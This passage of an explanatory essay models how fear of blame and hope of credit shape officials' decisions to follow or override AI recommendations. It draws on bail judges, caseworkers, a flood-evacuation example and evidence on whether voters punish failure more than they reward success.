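With Δ_II = 5, the threshold for jailing falls from 20% to 10%, so a judge who puts the chance of harm between 10% and 20% will wrongly jail the defendant. At 15%, the public's expected loss is 0.6 from release and 0.85 from jail. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 1.35, so the judge chooses jail.

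A penalty can also push officials toward risk. If the system recommended the risky option and the official's caution proves needless, the official incurs an extra loss of Δ_I, which raises the threshold to (c_I + Δ_I)/(c_I + Δ_I + c_II). McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in many settings. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and a manager who turns down a good applicant never sees how well that person would have done the job.

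An official who does not fear blame might defer to a recommendation just as much as one who does. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same thresholds from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and an official weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, Δ_II equals (λ − 1) × c_II. A penalty of 5 corresponds to a λ of 2.25, which is also the figure the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

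Friction works differently because officials face it on every override, however the override turns out. If the friction is *d*, the threshold against a safe recommendation becomes (c_I − *d*)/(c_I + c_II). With the same figures, a *d* of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 10%, the same effect as a penalty of 5 for failure. If *d* were above 1, the official would follow the system even when certain that it was wrong. Small but certain burdens, such as the form that IPIC caseworkers fill in to reject a recommendation, could therefore deter as many overrides as a rare scandal.

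### Lost information and withheld advice

The public loses something when officials defer out of fear, because officials may know things the system doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess show this with an example in which the official and the system each see a different random number between 0 and 1. The risky option causes harm if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The system recommends the safe option when its number is above one half.

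With the costs used above, the paper's formulas give an expected cost to the public of 0.40 when the official decides alone. A recommendation cuts this to 0.20 if there is no override penalty, and to 0.206 if the penalty, Δ_II, is 5. Even an enormous penalty would raise the expected cost only to 0.225. So in this example, an official who fears the penalty still does much better with a recommendation than without one.

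But if officials face enormous penalties for overrides in both directions, including overly cautious ones, the expected loss rises to about 0.63, well above the loss with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that a recommendation can do more harm than good when the penalties are very high and the official has much better information than the system. For example, a minister who feared such penalties would disregard the engineer's call about the unfinished levee.

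Penalties for mistaken overrides distort decisions most when officials are uncertain. Even a large penalty won't sway an official who is sure of the answer, because they don't expect to be wrong. But if an official could easily be wrong either way, they have a strong reason to follow the system's recommendation, since they would be blamed less for a mistake made by following it.

One remedy is to give the feared recommendation less often. If judges hardly ever dare to release someone whom the system recommends jailing, the designers should have it recommend jail only when the evidence is stronger. Another is to have the system answer "don't know" when it is unsure. In the example with random numbers, splitting the system's range into three equal parts and making the middle one neutral cuts the expected loss from 0.206 to 0.136. Most of that gain comes from the extra information that three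 possible answers carry compared with two. Even without any penalty, the same change would cut the loss from 0.20 to 0.133.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider systems that show a risk score instead of a recommendation. Officials may read a high score as advice, so the designers could hide scores near the threshold, where they are least useful for deciding what to do. Hiding scores removes information, which would make decisions worse if officials did not fear overriding. When they do fear it, hiding a narrow band of scores can improve decisions overall.

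The minister's case is close enough for this remedy to apply. With the invented figures, evacuation is the better choice if the chance of failure is above 2%, and the system's estimate was 1%. A system designed to make no recommendation in close cases might have left this decision to the minister. But the remedy works only if the lack of a recommendation doesn't expose the official to blame. If people came to read "don't know" as "take no chances", the official would face a penalty again.

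Removing the penalty isn't always desirable either. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the official and the system's designer agree about how bad each of the two mistakes is. But if a judge cares too little about jailing harmless people, a penalty for overriding the system could improve the judge's decisions, even though it leads the judge to make less use of what they know.

### Adding credit

McLaughlin and Spiess have no term for credit. In their model, an official who overrides the system and turns out to be right gets the better outcome and nothing else. But it is simple to extend the model by giving that official a reward, *K*. Taking the risk against a safe recommendation then makes sense for the official when *p* is no higher than

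(c_I + *K*) / (c_I + *K* + c_II + Δ_II).

With c_I = 1, c_II = 4 and Δ_II = 5, this gives the following thresholds.

| Credit for a successful override (*K*) | The official takes the risk up to | Compared with the best threshold, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Too cautious |
| 0.5 | 14% | Too cautious |
| 1.25 | 20% | Right |
| 2 | 25% | Too bold |
| 5 | 40% | Far too bold |

When an override has a 20% chance of causing harm, it is four times as likely to succeed as to fail. Expected credit therefore equals expected blame if the credit for a success is a quarter as large as the blame for a failure, as with credit of 1.25 and blame of 5.

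Credit a quarter the size of blame is enough because harm already matters four times as much as needless caution. Blame of 5 raises the official's loss on a harmful override from 4 to 9, and credit of 1.25 raises the gain on a successful one from 1 to 2.25. Both are 2.25 times their real value, so the official's priorities stay the same as the public's.

This weakens the longer argument for deferring, in which officials defer because blame for a bad outcome weighs more than credit for a good one. Even if blame weighed three times as much as credit here, officials would still override too often, and if the two weighed the same, officials would be reckless. Some negativity bias is therefore compatible with good decisions and may even be necessary. The anti-herding incentive in Levy's model would also add to *K*.

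### Why the minister needs so much credit

The quarter comes from a case in which overriding the system means taking a risk that usually pays off. In the river case, the minister overrides the system by being cautious, and the override looks successful only if the levee fails.

In the invented figures, a needless evacuation kills two people and wrongly staying kills 98 more than leaving would have, which puts the threshold for evacuating at 2%. At that threshold, an evacuation is 49 times as likely to look needless as to save anyone, so credit would have to be 49 times as large as the override penalty to keep the threshold at 2%.

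The minister has a larger margin than that, because the engineer's call raised the estimate to 5%. Suppose the minister measures blame in lives, so that a penalty of 3 is as bad as three more deaths. Anyone who lets fear of criticism influence an evacuation is implicitly making this kind of trade, though few ministers would admit it. Without any credit, a penalty of just over 3 is enough to stop the minister from evacuating the town. If the penalty is 5, the minister will evacuate only if a successful rescue brings credit worth more than 35.

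The odds reverse if the system recommends evacuation. A minister who puts the chance of failure at 5% and keeps everyone at home will look right 95% of the time. Even with a penalty of 5 for being wrong, credit worth about three and a half deaths would make this bad decision worthwhile for the minister. So when disasters are rare, fear of blame should discourage overrides most when the system advises against precautions, and credit should encourage them most when it recommends precautions. A government that worries only about timid officials could miss the danger of ministers who build a reputation for staying calm by ignoring warnings.

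### Do voters punish more than they reward?

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions rather than claim credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. This leads politicians to keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats and shift responsibility to others. If they use an AI system, they can also blame it for unpopular decisions.

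*The blame game* (Hood, 2010) sorts methods of avoiding blame into three basic strategies: managing how events look, moving responsibility elsewhere, and choosing procedures that leave little to criticise. An official who follows an AI might hope to do all three at once. Boerbaitz's review of the book, also titled *The Blame Game*, explains that Hood sees blame as a lasting influence on how institutions work, so officials may look for protection even when no scandal is in sight.

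Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) distinguishes two reasons voters could be harder on failure. They may be loss-averse, or they may pay more attention to negative information. Publicity would help a minister if voters who focus on bad news might otherwise never hear about a rescue, but loss-averse voters could hear all about it and still give it too little weight.

The best test of whether such a bias affects elections comes from English councils. From 2002, the independent Audit Commission rated each council's services from zero to four stars. *Democracy and Government Performance* (Boyne, James and colleagues, 2009) compared these ratings with the results of 276 elections in 134 councils. It tracked how the governing party's vote changed within the same council as the council's rating changed, adjusting for the party's previous vote, the local economy and other influences.

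Voters seem to have punished governing parties for low council ratings without rewarding them for high ones. After a rating of zero or one star, the governing party or coalition won about 3.4 percentage points less of the vote than after two stars. After three or four stars, it won only 0.5 points more than after two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it first looks. The margin of error allows for a reward of up to about 2.6 points, and Boyne and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the punishment exceeded the reward. In their analysis of changes in the ratings, about 2.3 points were lost after a fall and none were gained after a rise, but the effect of a fall was only marginally significant. A more detailed score from 0 to 100 had no detectable effect on votes, and neither did residents' satisfaction with services.

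Voters may respond mainly to simple labels. That would hurt the minister, because "overruled the AI" is a simpler label than "judged the risk to be 5% instead of 1%."

Suppose, for rough illustration, that credit for overrides were about a seventh of blame, as in these elections. In the earlier example with a penalty of 5, *K* would be 0.7 and the official would accept a risk of up to 16%. That is still too cautious, but it is more than halfway from 10% back to 20%. Even a strong bias against failure distorts decisions only modestly when most overrides succeed and people notice them.

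Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Risky business?*, reached a different conclusion about voters. They counted every law that cut or expanded pensions or unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014, and estimated how much each reform changed support for the government in opinion polls the following year. Their main estimates adjust for the economy and the government's time in office, and use about 50 years of data for each country.

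| Reform | Change in support after a cutback, in points | Change in support after an expansion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment protection | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The difference in size between reward and punishment was statistically clear only for British unemployment protection, where the reward was larger. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters' negativity bias doesn't carry over directly into support for governments. They also found that governments could offset blame for a cut by expanding something else in the same year.

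This study also has problems. Danish governments lost support when they expanded unemployment protection, so that row provides no evidence about rewards. The tests for Britain sort the data into two groups, Labour and Conservative governments, which makes their margins of error unreliable.

Lee and colleagues suggest that voters may react more strongly to cuts than to expansions, but that politicians hide cuts in technical details and advertise expansions. If so, the reactions appear equal partly because politicians succeed in avoiding blame. Officials who override an AI might find it harder to hide their decision, because the system records what they rejected.

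### Why bad news may travel further

Some of the bias could come from the press. In *Good news and bad news* (2006), Stuart Soroka found that British media coverage and public opinion both reacted more strongly to bad economic developments than to good ones. But when Gambetti, Maffei-Faccioli and Zoi (2023) studied coverage of unemployment figures in three major US newspapers, they found that it reacted more to negative shocks only because those shocks had different effects on unemployment itself. After accounting for this, they found no significant bias.

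People still changed their consumption in response to bad news but not good news, and bad news changed their expectations more because it was more informative. Perhaps voters also learn more from an official's failures than from successes. But this would be a poor reason to treat the minister harshly. A dry town is very weak evidence about the minister's judgment, since the levee would probably have held even if the engineer was right.

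Journalists see a difference in timing between good and bad news. In *Negative economic news gets more coverage in newspapers than positive news* (2020), Damstra, a researcher who interviewed economic journalists, explains that good trends often build gradually, while bankruptcies and redundancies happen suddenly, which makes them better news.

If a minister overrides the AI system and orders an evacuation just before a flood, film of water pouring into empty bedrooms would show everyone what the minister prevented. Most prevention leaves no such pictures. If the minister had instead overridden the system a year earlier and paid to finish the levee, the river would have risen and fallen, and nobody could say whether the work had mattered. Officials who prevent disasters early may therefore earn less credit than those who rescue people at the last minute, even if early prevention saves more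 lives.

Judges have a similar problem. Most defendants they release against advice may behave well, but nobody reports that a defendant appeared in court as required. Suppose a judge earned a credit of 5 for each success that people noticed, equal to the penalty for a failure. If people noticed every failure but only one success in twenty, the credit would raise the judge's threshold only from 10% to 12%. The overrides that succeed most often are also the least likely to attract attention.

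Officials' superiors may overlook successes too. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Nielsen and Moynihan, who found that giving elected officials data on public service performance made them more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when performance was poor. If Home Office managers read their reports on IPIC in this way, they would blame a caseworker for rejecting a recommendation when the case ended badly, but give no credit for the many more rejections that spared people pointless enforcement visits.

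### What the public learns about the advice

Officials can't receive blame or credit for an override that nobody knows about. When disclosure depends on the outcome, secrecy can lead to worse decisions than openness. The table shows what would happen to an official with the same costs as before (c_I = 1 and c_II = 4) if a known failure brought blame of 5 and a known success brought credit of 1.25.

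| When people learn what the system recommended | The official takes the risk up to |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| Only after harm | 10% |
| Only after a success | 36% |
| Always | 20% |

Advice would be disclosed after harm if a government kept it confidential until an inquiry published it, and after success if ministers controlled the record and leaked the flattering parts. Publishing every recommendation on a fixed schedule avoids both distortions in this example, but only because the credit happens to be a quarter of the blame. If people ignored the successes, regular publication would have the same effect as disclosure only after harm.

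### Leaders with something to lose

So far, every unit of blame or credit has counted equally. But an elected politician often cares about whether a decision makes the difference between winning and losing office.

Suppose a minister whose party faces an election soon cares only about winning it. A needless evacuation against the system's advice would cut the party's lead by 6 points, while a successful one would add 2. Keeping people at home would cut the lead by 12 points if the levee fails and leave it unchanged if the levee holds. The minister puts the chance of failure at 5%.

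| Lead before the decision | Chance of winning after evacuating | Chance of winning after staying | Better for the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 100% | 95% | Evacuate |
| 4 points ahead | 5% | 95% | Stay |
| 1 point behind | 5% | 0% | Evacuate |
| 5 points behind | 0% | 0% | No difference |

Blame for a failed override is three times as large as credit for a successful one in every row, yet the best choice changes with the polls. With a 10-point lead, the party would still win after criticism of a needless evacuation but not after 100 deaths, so the minister overrides the system and evacuates. With a 4-point lead, the criticism alone would lose the election, so the minister follows the system and hopes it is right. A minister who is slightly behind will lose without a dramatic rescue, so overriding is again the best choice.

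That minister is gambling for resurrection, a term the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke used in a 1994 article about war. A leader who expects to be voted out for losing a war has reason to keep fighting, even with little chance of victory, because losing later would be no worse for the leader than losing now. Voters find this hard to prevent because the leader knows more than they do about how the war is going.

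A desperate minister wants a long shot, and has little reason to override an AI that recommends one. But an AI designed to limit expected losses will usually advise against long shots, so leaders who are losing will probably override it more often than leaders who are narrowly ahead.

If the minister is far behind, nothing that happens by the river can change the election, so the minister may as well do what is best for the town. The same applies to officials whose jobs are completely secure, such as a judge with life tenure who doesn't want a promotion.

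None of this makes leaders' incentives good. The minister in the table who is slightly behind evacuates for the wrong reason, and would be just as willing to evacuate if the engineer had never called and the true risk were 1%.

### Measuring blame and credit together

Albright found that Kentucky judges changed their decisions when a recommendation appeared, but their behaviour doesn't reveal how much blame or credit they expected. According to *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, analysts often cite credit and blame as motives, although the components of each are not well understood. To find out which is stronger, researchers would have to measure both in the same units and for the same decision.

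Surveys of the public could start by including decisions that turned out well, which the probation study by Ozer and colleagues left out. Participants would read about and rate an official who followed or overrode an AI's recommendation, and whose decision turned out well or badly. The difference in ratings between officials who overrode the AI and those who followed it would be the override penalty when the decision turned out badly, and the credit when it turned out well.

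It would be hard to get a precise answer from surveys, though. If the penalty were five points on a 100-point scale, credit of 1.25 points would cancel it in the example where most overrides succeed. Judging by how much ratings varied in the probation study, detecting a difference that small would take about 10,000 people per version. The survey would be more useful for cases like the minister's, where credit has to be many times larger than blame because the levee so seldom fails. A few hundred people per version could show whether credit is close to that large.

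Officials' own behaviour may be easier to measure. Researchers could give caseworkers cases with a stated chance of harm, ranging from 1% to 50%, and find the point at which each caseworker switches from the risky option to the safe one. The AI system would recommend the safe option every time. Caseworkers would know that the system had only the same information they did, so its advice would give them no reason to change their estimate of the risk.

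The researchers would then vary whether the supervisor sees no overrides, only those that ended badly, only those that ended well, or all of them, and each caseworker would know which applied. If caseworkers switched at 20% when the supervisor saw no overrides and at 10% when the supervisor saw only failures, the formula would put the penalty at five times the loss from needless caution. The researchers could measure the value of credit in the same units from the group whose supervisor saw only successes. A further group given no recommendation would show whether caseworkers defer even when nobody can blame them, as loss aversion predicts. The supervisor's opinion would have to affect something the caseworkers cared about, such as a promotion, because people may be braver when nothing is at stake.

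Researchers would also need to know how often people find out about overrides in practice. They could sample overrides from an agency's records, including the successful ones, and count how many came up in a newspaper, a complaint or a performance review. Comparing the careers of the officials involved would also help, as long as they allowed for the possibility that more capable officials override at different times and for better reasons.

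Emergency exercises, which many governments run, could test whether expected blame outweighs expected credit, since no minister will ever decide on enough real floods. A simulated flood could include an AI adviser, a phone call from an engineer and a press conference the next morning. Organisers could run it with different groups of ministers and senior officials, telling some beforehand that the press conference would cover the AI's advice and others that the advice would stay secret. If fewer of those who expected disclosure overrode the AI and evacuated the town, expected blame would have outweighed expected credit for them, and if more did, the reverse would be true.
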